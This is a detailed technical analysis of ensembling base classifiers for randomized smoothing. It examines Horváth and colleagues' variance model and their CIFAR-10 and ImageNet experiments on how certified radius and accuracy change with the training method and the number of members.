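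Zero covariance is weaker than independence. Suppose one seed produces a network whose scores are all twice as large as another's. Its clean margin and its response to noise both double, so the two components are dependent. Their covariance is still zero because noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it. Doubling every score does not change the network's own radius, but in an ensemble it gives that network twice the other's influence on the average, and the variance model does not account for this.

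### How similarly the members respond to noise

Horváth and colleagues tested whether the covariance between two members is a scaled-down copy of a single member's covariance. They computed the covariance matrices for all 1,225 pairs of networks at σ_ε = 0.25 and plotted them beside the model's version. The differences were hard to see, even when plotted separately.

The fitted values in that comparison were ζ_c = 0.0051 and ζ_p = 0.8519. In the main text, the values for a single randomly chosen image are ζ_c ≈ 0 and ζ_p ≈ 0.82, based on the median ratio of between-member to within-member covariance.

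A ζ_c near zero is what independent seeds should produce, and it means that averaging k members reduces the training variance to about 1/k.

ζ_p is more informative, and its high value means that these networks responded to the noise in much the same way. If the scores were linear, a correlation of 0.82 would put the members' gradients only about 35 degrees apart. The earlier worked example used ζ = 0.4, and ten members increased the radius by 47%. The table applies the same formula to the measured values, and its radius factor includes only the effect of reducing the noise variance.

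| Members k | Noise variance left, ζ_p = 0.82 | Radius factor | Noise variance left, ζ_p = 0.85 | Radius factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.07 | 90% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 86% | 1.08 | 88% | 1.07 |
| 10 | 84% | 1.09 | 87% | 1.07 |
| 50 | 82% | 1.10 | 85% | 1.08 |
| No limit | 82% | 1.10 | 85% | 1.08 |

At least 82% of the noise variance therefore remains no matter how many members the ensemble has, and the certified radius of a typical trained network grows by at most about 10%. Even an unlimited number of these members reduces the noise variance only as much as 1.2 independent members would.

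These figures may not hold exactly for margins, because Horváth and colleagues estimated ζ_p from scores. Suppose two classes' scores each have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 within one network, so the margin also has variance 1. If every between-member covariance is 0.82 times the within-member one, the margin's ζ_p is also 0.82. But if the covariance between the two classes across members is 0.45 instead of the 0.41 the model predicts, the margin's ζ_p falls to 0.74 and the largest radius factor rises from 1.10 to 1.16. A deviation that is hard to see in a plot of the scores can therefore noticeably change the radius.

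The 10% ceiling seems too low as a prediction of ACR. For the same architecture, training method and noise level, Horváth and colleagues report an ACR of 0.434 for one network and 0.517 for 50, an increase of 19%. Several things that the two-class calculation leaves out could explain the difference. ζ_p may be lower on other images, and members may have different runner-up classes, which would make averaging more helpful. The cap on certified radii could also contribute. The certified radius excludes any part of a member's true radius above the cap, so reducing the differences between members can raise the mean certified radius.

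### Fifty members or fifty times as many samples

Horváth and colleagues use the fitted model to predict the expected certified radius for the randomly chosen image, starting from one network and 1,000 noisy copies. Going to 50 networks increases the predicted radius by 191%, while keeping one network and drawing 50 times as many noisy copies increases it by 28%. Both options take 50,000 network evaluations.

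More samples help less than an ensemble because they only move CERTIFY's lower bound closer to p_A, without changing p_A. The 28% gain implies that p_A was about 0.70 for the single network. At that value, 1,000 samples typically give a lower bound of 0.65 and a radius of 0.098, while 50,000 give 0.69 and 0.127. With unlimited samples the radius would be 0.131, so more sampling could add at most about a third to the radius at 1,000 samples. The ensemble's 191% gain corresponds to a p_A of about 0.91.

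Reducing noise variance cannot produce a gain this large, since ζ_p limits its effect to about 10%. Most of the 191% must come from the training component, which the model also averages away when it calculates p_A. In the two-class version of the model, the reported percentages imply that noise caused only about 17% of the margin's variance on this image and differences between seeds caused the rest.

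Once an ensemble is trained, its seeds are fixed. The next table uses the two-class model to compare the radius calculated from the average p_A over possible training runs with the average radius of the networks or ensembles those runs would produce. It assumes ζ_p = 0.82, ζ_c = 0 and unlimited samples.

| | One network | 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| Average p_A over possible trainings | 70% | 91% |
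| Radius calculated from that average | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Chance over seeds that the correct class wins | 72% | over 99.9% |
| Mean radius, wrong answers counted as zero | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The two radii for a single network differ so much because few networks would have a p_A near 70%. Most would classify a large majority of the noisy copies correctly or a large majority incorrectly, and the 70% is an average over both kinds. The ensemble almost always gets this image right, while a single network fails in more than a quarter of training runs. But the mean radius falls slightly, because averaging also removes the unusually large radii that some seeds produce. The 191% gain therefore applies to a hypothetical network with the average p_A, and users should not expect it from a trained ensemble on such an image.

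These figures were back-calculated from two percentages and would change somewhat with more classes. The percentages are predictions of the fitted model, although Horváth and colleagues did plot the model's p_A for this image beside the frequency they observed by sampling. A single image cannot show how common such large gains are. On an image that nearly every seed classifies correctly by a wide margin, the training component would hardly affect p_A.

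### Beyond one small network

Horváth and colleagues tested their own model, judged the fit mostly by eye, and fitted the model's parameters to the same networks they tested it on. The covariance plots cover only σ_ε = 0.25, whereas many of their main results use 0.5 or 1.0. Those results also rely heavily on other training methods and on ResNet110, which has more than six times as many parameters as ResNet20. Consistency training, for example, should shrink the noise component, but whether the remainder is more or less similar across members would have to be measured.

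The missing measurements would take little compute. The timings in the paper suggest that ten ResNet110 networks could process 100 images with 1,000 noise draws each in about five minutes on one graphics card. Horváth and colleagues released their code and their trained networks, so other groups would not need to train new ones.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, applied the same ζ_c and ζ_p model to sensor readings and other time series. Their method trains one network and averages its outputs over several fixed masks, each hiding about a tenth of the input. For one series at noise level 0.4, they plotted the margin over 1,000 noise draws for a single network, an ensemble of five separately trained networks and two versions of the masking method. The ensemble and both masking versions had narrower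 margin distributions than the single network, with fewer margins below zero.

The masking method kept the mean score for the top class close to that of the single network, as the model assumes, but the ensemble of five shifted it. Such a shift is expected when seeds matter, because a single trained network's mean score may differ from the average over seeds. The example supports the idea that averaging narrows the margin, though again for only one input, from the dataset that Dong and colleagues considered most vulnerable to attack.

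Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, estimate the variances and covariance of two members' margins separately for each image and rival class, so they don't have to infer the correlation between margins from the scores. To imitate different training seeds without retraining, they add small random numbers to some of each network's weights. These copies probably differ less than networks trained from scratch, so the method may understate the training component of the variance.

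Liu and colleagues use the estimates to set each member's weight on a given image. On CIFAR-10 they used ten noisy copies of the image and ten altered versions of each network. If the true correlation under noise were 0.82, ten noise draws would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.11. For a single image, that is too imprecise to tell whether an ensemble could increase the radius by a factor of at most 1.04 or at most 1.19, although averaging the estimates over many images would narrow the range.

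## Controlled experiments: ensembles against their best member

Horváth and colleagues tested whether an ensemble gets larger certificates than its best member on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gain depended heavily on how the members were trained. An ensemble of ten networks trained with Gaussian augmentation had an ACR up to 21% higher than one such network, while with SmoothAdv the gain was as small as 1.3%.

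### How the tests worked

For CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues trained ten ResNet110 networks with each of three methods (Gaussian augmentation, consistency training and SmoothAdv) at each of three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0), varying only the random seed within each group of ten. For consistency training, they used the settings that had given the highest ACR in the original work, so poor tuning does not explain the single networks' results.

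The experiments used the usual CERTIFY settings (n = 100,000 and α = 0.001) for both single networks and ensembles. To save time, they covered 500 images per dataset, using every twentieth image in the CIFAR-10 test set and every hundredth in the ImageNet validation set.

An ensemble should beat its best member, not just an average one. On CIFAR-10, the researchers chose the best member using 500 other test images and reported its results on the main 500. A user with spare labelled images could choose a member the same way, although it might not be the best on the main 500. On ImageNet, they chose the member that did best on the same test images used for the reported results, which slightly favours the single network.

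The single Gaussian-trained network is a fair baseline. At noise level 0.5, its certified accuracy is within one percentage point of Cohen and colleagues' figures at every listed radius up to 1.25.

### Ten networks on CIFAR-10

The table shows the results at noise level 0.5, with certified accuracies in percent.

| Measure | Gaussian, k = 1 | Gaussian, k = 10 | Consistency, k = 1 | Consistency, k = 10 | SmoothAdv, k = 1 | SmoothAdv, k = 10 |
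|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.535 | 0.648 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| r = 0 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| r = 0.25 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| r = 0.5 | 42.2 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| r = 0.75 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| r = 1.0 | 22.0 | 29.8 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| r = 1.25 | 14.8 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
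| r = 1.5 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| r = 1.75 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 23.4 | 25.0 |

With Gaussian training, the ensemble does better at every radius. The gain is largest in the middle of the range, at nearly eight percentage points for radii from 0.5 to 1.0. Horváth and colleagues also cite an improvement of up to 45% in certified accuracy, which comes from radius 1.75, where the number of certified images rose from 33 to 48 out of 500.

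At large radii, the ensemble's certified accuracy is close to what it would be if each of the single network's radii had grown by 21%, as the ACR did. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 would then equal the single network's at 0.83, about 29%, and at radius 1.5 it would be about 15%. The ensemble reached 29.8% and 15.0%. At radius 0.25, the same calculation gives about 56%, but the ensemble reached 60.4%. Larger radii cannot correct a misclassified image, so some of the gain at small radii must come from the extra images that the ensemble classifies correctly.

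At most radii, SmoothAdv's ensemble gains one to three points, but it loses one image at radii 0 and 0.5. Training method still affects ACR more than ensembling does, since one consistency-trained network (0.708) beats an ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained networks (0.648). But the Gaussian ensemble certifies more images than that single network at radii up to 0.5, and fewer from 0.75 onwards.

The next table gives the ACR of one ResNet110 and of ten at all three noise levels.

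| Training | σ_ε = 0.25 | σ_ε = 0.5 | σ_ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.450 → 0.541 (+20.2%) | 0.535 → 0.648 (+21.1%) | 0.532 → 0.607 (+14.1%) |
| Consistency | 0.546 → 0.583 (+6.8%) | 0.708 → 0.756 (+6.8%) | 0.778 → 0.809 (+4.0%) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.527 → 0.560 (+6.3%) | 0.707 → 0.730 (+3.3%) | 0.844 → 0.855 (+1.3%) |

Horváth and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks consistently improve on their strongest member's ACR by 5% to 21%. The 21% is right, but the 5% is too high, because three of these nine ensembles gain less than that. Ensembles of five consistency-trained ResNet20s also gain less than 5% at every noise level, with improvements of 2.9% to 4.6%. The abstract's record ACR for CIFAR-10, 0.86, comes from the SmoothAdv ensemble at noise level 1.0, which has the smallest gain in the table. A single SmoothAdv network had an ACR of 0.844.

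### Three networks on ImageNet

Training a single consistency-trained ResNet50 for ImageNet took 85 hours on four graphics cards, and the ImageNet ensembles have only three members. Three members were enough for a clear gain. With consistency training at noise level 1.0, the best member had an ACR of 1.022 and the ensemble 1.108, an increase of 8.4%. Certified accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.6% at radius 0, from 29.4% to 34.0% at radius 1.5 and from 13.4% to 16.4% at radius 3.5. ACR also rose by 7.7% at noise level 0.5 (from 0.806 to 0.868) and by 5.6% at noise level 0.25 (from 0.516 to 0.545).

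These three networks gained about twice as much at noise level 1.0 as ten did on CIFAR-10 with the same training method. This may be because with 1,000 classes the members more often have different runner-up classes, and averaging can then enlarge the smallest margin. Horváth and colleagues did not test this.

For Gaussian training on ImageNet, the main results compare the ensemble with a single network that is not one of its members. The ensemble has an ACR of 0.968 and the single network 0.875, a gain of 10.6%, but the appendix lists the ensemble's three members at 0.849, 0.856 and 0.839. The ensemble's gain over the best of these is 13.1%. The 0.875 network may come from the results that Cohen and colleagues released, which Horváth and colleagues used for Gaussian training at the two lower noise levels.

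An ensemble can beat its own members without being much better than other single networks. At noise level 0.25, Zhai and colleagues had reported an ACR of 0.544 for one MACER network, against 0.545 for the ensemble of three. At noise level 1.0, their network had a lower ACR than the consistency ensemble (1.008 against 1.108) but classified more images correctly at radius 0 (48% against 44.6%).

### Why Gaussian-trained networks gain the most

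Part of the explanation is that the other methods already remove some of the variance that averaging members would reduce. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, describe consistency training as a way to reduce the variance of a network's predictions under Gaussian noise. For one image of a handwritten digit, they plotted the margin (here a difference of log-probabilities) over 10,000 noise draws. The consistency-trained network had smaller margins than the Gaussian-trained one, but they varied less.

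This cannot be the whole explanation. In the two-class model, an ensemble multiplies the true radius by a factor that depends only on ζ_p and k. A steadier network should therefore gain the same percentage as an unsteady one, and more in absolute terms because its radius starts out larger. In the experiments, it gained less by both measures.

The ceiling on certified radii, which is 1.91 at noise level 0.5, accounts for some of the difference. Among the images that each single network classifies correctly, 10% have a radius of at least 1.75 under Gaussian training, 26% under consistency training and 44% under SmoothAdv. An ensemble can add at most 0.16 to any of these radii.

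The other methods also leave fewer contested images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, plotted the distribution of p_A for the correct class over CIFAR-10 and found that methods designed for smoothing left more images with a p_A close to 0 or 1 than Gaussian training did. Averaging does little for an image whose noisy copies are nearly all misclassified, and the ceiling limits how much it can help when nearly all are classified correctly.

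The CIFAR-10 results above fit this account. Between radius 0 and radius 1.0, the single Gaussian network's certified accuracy drops by 44 points and the SmoothAdv network's by only 15. Certified accuracy at a given radius improves when images with certified radii just below it move above it, and SmoothAdv leaves few such images. A higher ζ_p among members trained for agreement could also contribute, but Horváth and colleagues did not measure it.

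Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using average certified radius (ACR), because methods can raise it by doing better on easy images at the expense of hard ones. At noise level 0.5, they measured the ratio of the size of training gradients from easy images (p_A above one half) to that from hard ones. The ratio was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 0.78 for consistency training and 1.00 for SmoothAdv, so the last two put relatively more weight on easy images than Gaussian training does. The paper also lists the ensemble paper among seven works that claimed the state of the art without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Müller and Vechev co-wrote both papers.

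The criticism matters little for the Gaussian ensembles on CIFAR-10. They improved on their chosen member at every noise level and every listed radius, including 0, so they did not trade hard images for easy ones. The criticism matters more for the other two methods at noise level 1.0, where the consistency ensemble had lower certified accuracy than the single network at three of eleven radii, and the SmoothAdv ensemble did at four. These losses were small, at most four images.

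### Ways of combining the members

Horváth and colleagues compared soft voting with three alternatives, using ten ResNet110s at noise level 0.25. In hard voting, each member casts one vote for its top class. Soft voting after softmax converts each member's scores into probabilities before averaging. Weighted soft voting gives each member a weight learned on separate images.

| Rule | Gaussian: ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.75 | Consistency: ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.75 |
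|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft voting | 0.541 | 83.4 | 42.0 | 0.583 | 76.8 | 51.6 |
| Hard voting | 0.529 | 83.8 | 40.6 | 0.574 | 77.2 | 50.6 |
| Soft voting after softmax | 0.540 | 84.0 | 41.8 | 0.584 | 77.0 | 51.8 |
| Weighted soft voting | 0.538 | 83.4 | 41.8 | 0.579 | 76.4 | 51.2 |

Hard voting has the lowest ACR of the combining rules under both training methods because it discards each member's confidence in its prediction. But with Gaussian training it keeps 87% of soft voting's gain over a single network, and with consistency training it keeps 76%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having several networks rather than from how they are combined.

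Converting scores to probabilities before averaging makes almost no difference. The conversion limits the influence of members whose scores are much larger than the others', which would otherwise dominate the average. The result suggests that such dominance is not a serious problem among networks that differ only in their seed.

Learned weights did slightly worse than equal weights. Ten networks of nearly equal quality should have nearly equal weights, so fitting the weights on a limited set of images mostly adds error. Other groups have tried learned weights in ensembles with more varied members.

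### Members of unequal quality

The three networks in the SmoothAdv ensemble on ImageNet differ in more than their random seed. Horváth and colleagues took them from Salman and colleagues, who had trained each against perturbations of a different maximum length, roughly 1, 2 and 4. The results at noise level 1.0 were as follows.

| Base classifier | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
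|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.011 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 33.8 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 14.4 |
| Member 2 | 1.002 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 16.4 |
| Member 3 | 0.927 | 32.0 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| All three | 1.065 | 38.6 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 27.6 | 24.6 | 21.2 | 18.8 |

The ensemble has a 5.3% higher ACR than its best member, and it matches or beats all three members from radius 1.0 onwards. At small radii it is worse than member 1, by 2.0 points at radius 0 and 2.6 points at radius 0.5. Someone who only needs small certificates would do better with member 1 alone, which takes a third of the compute.

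The variance model does not cover this case because it assumes that all members have the same expected margin. Soft voting averages scores, so one weak member with a strongly negative margin can make the ensemble misclassify an image that the other two classify correctly.

Horváth and colleagues also combined networks from different training methods on CIFAR-10, at what appears to be noise level 0.25.

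| Measure | SmoothAdv | MACER | Consistency | SmoothAdv and consistency | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.542 | 0.518 | 0.546 | 0.572 | 0.567 |
| r = 0 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| r = 0.25 | 65.4 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| r = 0.5 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| r = 0.75 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 48.0 |

The paper calls the ensemble of all three models strictly better than any individual model, but at radius 0.75 it only ties with SmoothAdv. The MACER network is the most accurate of the three at small radii and the least accurate at large ones. Adding it to an ensemble of the other two raises accuracy by 2.8 points at radius 0, lowers it by 2.6 points at radius 0.75, and reduces ACR from 0.572 to 0.567.

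The pair gains 4.8% over its better member, while three consistency-trained ResNet20s gained only 3.0% at noise level 0.25. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that mixing two well-matched methods is worse per member than repeating one. Horváth and colleagues consider gains from mixing methods significantly smaller than gains from combining similar networks, but they refer to results for larger ensembles, including the ten ResNet110s.

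### Could the gains be luck?

The random seed could distort a comparison between one ensemble and one network. To measure this effect, Horváth and colleagues evaluated 50 ResNet20s for each of two training methods at noise level 0.25, both individually and as ten ensembles of five. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds.

| Measure | Gaussian, k = 1 | Gaussian, k = 5 | Consistency, k = 1 | Consistency, k = 5 |
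|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.4350 ± 0.0046 | 0.4994 ± 0.0025 | 0.5202 ± 0.0049 | 0.5445 ± 0.0017 |
| r = 0.25 | 61.08 ± 1.08 | 66.58 ± 0.62 | 63.57 ± 0.86 | 64.90 ± 0.66 |
| r = 0.5 | 43.74 ± 0.86 | 51.04 ± 0.76 | 54.22 ± 1.03 | 56.86 ± 0.49 |
| r = 0.75 | 27.58 ± 0.88 | 36.38 ± 0.42 | 44.30 ± 0.89 | 47.94 ± 0.68 |

The average ACR gain is 14 single-network standard deviations for Gaussian training and 5 for consistency training. The best of 50 networks would typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, with an ACR of about 0.445 for Gaussian training and 0.531 for consistency training. An average ensemble of five has a higher ACR than this under both training methods, so its advantage does not depend on comparing it with a poor seed. Ensembles also vary less from one set of seeds to another.

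In the same data, the ranking on spare images was a poor guide to performance on the main test images. The top-ranked Gaussian ResNet20 had an ACR of 0.434 on the main test images, no better than the average of all 50. The top-ranked consistency-trained network had 0.528, about 1.6 standard deviations above average. "Strongest member" on CIFAR-10 therefore means the strongest on the spare images, and another member may well have done better on the main test images.

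These standard deviations cover only the choice of seed, because every network was evaluated on the same 500 images. With a certified accuracy near 50%, the choice of images adds a standard error of about 2.2 points. Much of this error cancels when two classifiers are compared on the same images, and the comparison then depends on how many images each certifies that the other does not. If the ensemble certifies six extra images (1.2 points) and loses none, a sign test just reaches the usual 5% significance level. If it also loses some, it needs a larger net gain.

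The published percentages give only the net change in certified images, not how many the ensemble gained and lost. At noise level 0.5, the Gaussian ensemble's net gain of 38 images at radius 0.5 would be strong evidence of an improvement even if it had gained 58 and lost 20. SmoothAdv's largest net gain at that noise level, 13 images at radius 1.25, would be convincing if the ensemble had lost none, but not if it had gained 33 and lost 20.

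CERTIFY's random noise adds a little more uncertainty. The paper lists what appears to be the same MACER network twice. Both entries have an ACR of 0.518, but their certified accuracies differ by two images at radius 0 and by two at radius 0.75. Differences of one or two images between a network and an ensemble are therefore uninformative.

Of the nine ACR gains for ResNet110, the 1.3% for SmoothAdv at noise level 1.0 is the most doubtful. Judging from the certified accuracies, radii vary so much between images there that each ACR has a standard error of about 0.055, five times the gain of 0.011. The gain would reach twice its own standard error only if the radii of the single network and the ensemble had a correlation of about 0.995 across images. Horváth and colleagues repeated the comparison with different seeds only for ResNet20, at one noise level and without SmoothAdv. Their claim of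 statistical significance is well supported for Gaussian training, but not for every ensemble they report.

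## Controlled experiments: how the gain changes with the number of members

Most of an ensemble's gain in average certified radius (ACR) comes from its first few members, whatever the training method. The clearest evidence comes from Horváth and colleagues, who combined between 1 and 50 ResNet20s on CIFAR-10. The shape of their curve of ACR against the number of members agrees well with the variance model, in which k members remove a fraction 1 − 1/k of the removable variance.

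### From one network to fifty

The table gives the ACR at each ensemble size and, in brackets, how much of the gain from 1 to 50 networks that size achieves. The last row gives the shares we would see if ACR rose in proportion to the variance removed. They are slightly higher than 1 − 1/k because 50 members remove only 98% of the variance.

| Training, noise level | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
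|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.486 (63%) | 0.500 (80%) | 0.510 (92%) | 0.517 |
| Gaussian, 1.0 | 0.538 | 0.579 (69%) | 0.590 (88%) | 0.592 (92%) | 0.597 |
| Consistency, 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.544 (70%) | 0.547 (83%) | 0.547 (83%) | 0.551 |
| Consistency, 1.0 | 0.757 | 0.777 (65%) | 0.779 (71%) | 0.784 (87%) | 0.788 |
| 1 − 1/k rule | 0% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 100% |

The total gain ranges from 4% for consistency training at noise level 1.0 to 19% for Gaussian training at 0.25, but the way it grows with the number of members varies much less. Averaged over the four series, the shares of the total gain are 67%, 80% and 88%, and every measured ACR is within 0.005 of the value the rule gives. Horváth and colleagues tabulate results for 1, 5 and 50 ResNet20s at noise level 0.5, where five networks achieved 84% of the gain from 50 with both training methods.

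The rule concerns variance, so ACR need not follow it exactly. A radius depends on one over the standard deviation, so part of the gain comes only with more members. This effect is small when the members respond similarly to noise. With the measured between-member correlation of 0.82, the two-class formula for the radius gives shares of 65%, 79% and 91%. A correlation of 0.4 would give 52%, 69% and 85%, which fits the measurements worse.

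Other effects can speed up the early gains. Once an image's radius reaches the ceiling set by the sample count, adding members can't increase it further. Images that change from wrong to right also raise ACR, and this part of the gain may grow at a different rate as members are added. Rounding also matters when the total gain is small. For consistency training at noise level 0.25, rounding ACR to three decimals can change a share of the gain by up to four percentage points.

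The good fit doesn't confirm the model's estimate of the correlation. The noise and training components of the variance both depend on k only through 1/k, so any quantity that changes smoothly and modestly with them will rise roughly as 1 − 1/k, whichever component is responsible.

In the first row of the table, the correlation would have to be about 0.70 for the two-class formula to explain the whole 19% gain. With that correlation, the formula predicts ACRs of 0.485, 0.498 and 0.508 at 3, 5 and 10 members, within about 0.002 of the measured values. But the correlation measured directly on these networks was 0.82 to 0.85. The formula's curve is therefore a good guide to how many members to use, though it doesn't reliably explain why they help.

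### Better members came first

Horváth and colleagues ranked the networks on held-out images and built each smaller ensemble from the top of the ranking. The members of a larger ensemble are therefore slightly weaker on average, which could make the gain level off earlier than it would with equally strong members. They acknowledge that other combinations might do better but say that trying them all would be infeasible.

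Their repeated runs at noise level 0.25 allow a rough check, with average results for all 50 single networks and for ten ensembles of five.

| Training | Average single network | Average ensemble of five | All 50 | Share of gain at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.435 | 0.499 | 0.517 | 79% |
| Consistency | 0.520 | 0.545 | 0.551 | 79% |

Gaussian and consistency training achieve the same share of the 50-member gain with five members when averages are used instead of top-ranked networks. That share is a little below the 82% expected from the rule. The ranking made little difference for Gaussian training. For consistency training, the top-ranked network was well above average, so the gain from 50 members is 4.4% over that network but 5.9% over an average one.

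A cleaner experiment would average the curve over many random orders of the networks. All 50 networks would need to process the same noisy copies only once. If the experimenter saves their scores, averaging the scores of any subset gives that subset's votes. For 500 images, 100,000 noisy copies of each and ten classes, the scores would take up about 100 gigabytes.

ACR changes little among the largest ensembles. At noise level 0.25, going from 10 members to 50 raises it by 0.007 with Gaussian training and 0.004 with consistency training. These increases are two to three times the standard deviation across five-member ensembles, so both are probably real, but they amount to only about 1% for five times the computation. Going from 5 members to 10 gives no gain with consistency training at noise level 0.25, and only 0.002 with Gaussian training at noise level 1.0. With only one ensemble of each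 size, such small changes could be departures from the rule or just the effect of the seeds.

### Certified accuracy can fall as members are added

ACR rises or stays level at every step in these series, but certified accuracy at a single radius sometimes falls. The table shows results for the consistency-trained ResNet20s at noise level 0.25.

| Radius | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
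|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| 0.25 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| 0.5 | 55.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| 0.75 | 45.2 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 50.2 |

An ensemble of 50 members certifies three fewer of the 500 images than an ensemble of 5 at radius 0.5, and thirteen more at radius 0.75. On these results, someone who needs a certified radius of 0.5 would have no reason to use more than three members. At 0.75, three members give only about half the gain that 50 do.

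Accuracy falls more on ImageNet at noise level 0.5. Adding a third consistency-trained network to a pair lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 58.6% to 57.0%, a difference of eight images, although it raises ACR from 0.851 to 0.868.

Some of this is chance, but the variance model also gives a reason to expect it. As members are added, the ensemble's average margin on an image approaches the average over all possible seeds. If that long-run average is slightly negative, a small ensemble with favourable seeds may still classify the image correctly, but a large one will not. The same can happen to an image whose long-run radius is just below the radius of interest.

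### ImageNet and other kinds of perturbation

Horváth and colleagues report ImageNet results for ensembles of two and three ResNet50s and for each member alone. Comparing each ensemble with the average of its own members largely removes the effect of member quality. By the 1 − 1/k rule, a pair should gain 75% as much as an ensemble of three.

| Training, noise level | Pair's average member | Pair | Average of all three | All three | Pair's gain as a share |
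|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, 0.25 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.512 | 0.545 | 73% |
| Consistency, 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.799 | 0.868 | 75% |
| Consistency, 1.0 | 1.006 | 1.086 | 1.006 | 1.108 | 78% |
| Gaussian, 1.0 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.848 | 0.968 | 76% |

The agreement is closer than expected from 500 images and one set of seeds, so some of it is luck. Still, the rule holds here for much larger networks and 1,000 classes.

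It does not hold for the SmoothAdv networks, which differ in quality because Salman and colleagues trained them against attacks of different strengths. The pair consists of the two weaker networks, and its ACR of 1.022 is barely above the 1.011 of the strongest network alone. Adding the strongest network as the third member raises ACR by 0.043. If the three networks were equally good, the third would have added about 0.02. The choice of the next network can therefore matter more than the number already in the ensemble.

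Horváth and colleagues also ran short series with other noise distributions. An ℓ0 certificate limits the number of pixels an attacker may change, and an ℓ1 certificate limits the sum of the absolute changes. Each ACR below is in the units of its own norm.

| Perturbation, dataset | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Share of the k = 10 gain at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.231 | 3.575 | 3.612 | 90% |
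| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.610 | 0.622 | 76% |
| 1 − 1/k rule | | | | 74% |

The ℓ1 series follows the rule. The ℓ0 series levels off much sooner. At a radius of five pixels, certified accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.2% with three members and only to 38.9% with ten. The choice of images is unlikely to be the cause, since this experiment used all 10,000 test images. The last seven members may add so little because an ℓ0 radius is a whole number of pixels, so a small increase in the top-class probability p_A often leaves it unchanged.

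On ImageNet, an ensemble of three members raised the average certified radius (ACR) for ℓ0 perturbations from 2.340 to 2.986. This 28% increase is larger than any that Horváth and colleagues report for ℓ2 perturbations. They did not test other ensemble sizes for ℓ0 perturbations on ImageNet.

### Sizes tested by other groups

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles of three and six members on CIFAR-10, using an average with learned weights. The smaller ensemble contains ResNets with 20, 26 and 32 layers, and the larger one adds ResNets with 50, 80 and 110 layers. With Gaussian training, the ACRs were as follows.

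| Noise level | Best of the three small networks | Three members | Best of all six networks | Six members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.520 | 0.491 | 0.560 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.630 | 0.574 | 0.680 |
| 1.0 | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.626 |

If all members are equally good, an ensemble of three should achieve 80% of the gain from six. At noise level 0.25, three achieve only 56%, with gains measured relative to the best small network. However, the larger networks are better classifiers, so going from three members to six increases both the number of members and their quality, and this comparison cannot test the 80% prediction.

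Their ImageNet results at noise level 0.5 show how much the quality of the members matters when their number is fixed. An ensemble of three ResNet50s reached an ACR of 0.816, 12% above its best member. An ensemble of one ResNet18, one ResNet34 and one ResNet50 reached 0.781, less than 8% above its best member.

Liu, Feng and colleagues also combined eight ResNet110s that differ only in their seed. Their ensembles gained 15%, 19% and 10% over the best member at noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Horváth and colleagues built ensembles of ten from the same architecture, which gained 20%, 21% and 14%. Under the rule, eight members and ten should give almost the same gain. The choice of baseline explains some of the gap, because Liu, Feng and colleagues compared each ensemble with whichever member did best on the test images.

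Their paper also contains a theorem about ensemble size, which compares an ensemble with the best weighted mixture that the available kind of network could form. If such a mixture exists, then with high probability an ensemble with a number of members proportional to 1/ε⁴ can be weighted to come within ε of the mixture's ACR. Halving the shortfall could therefore take 16 times as many members. In the variance model, the shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/k, so twice as many would be enough. The measured curves look like those of the variance model. The theorem requires many more members partly because it covers a much wider range of mixtures than an equal average of similar networks.

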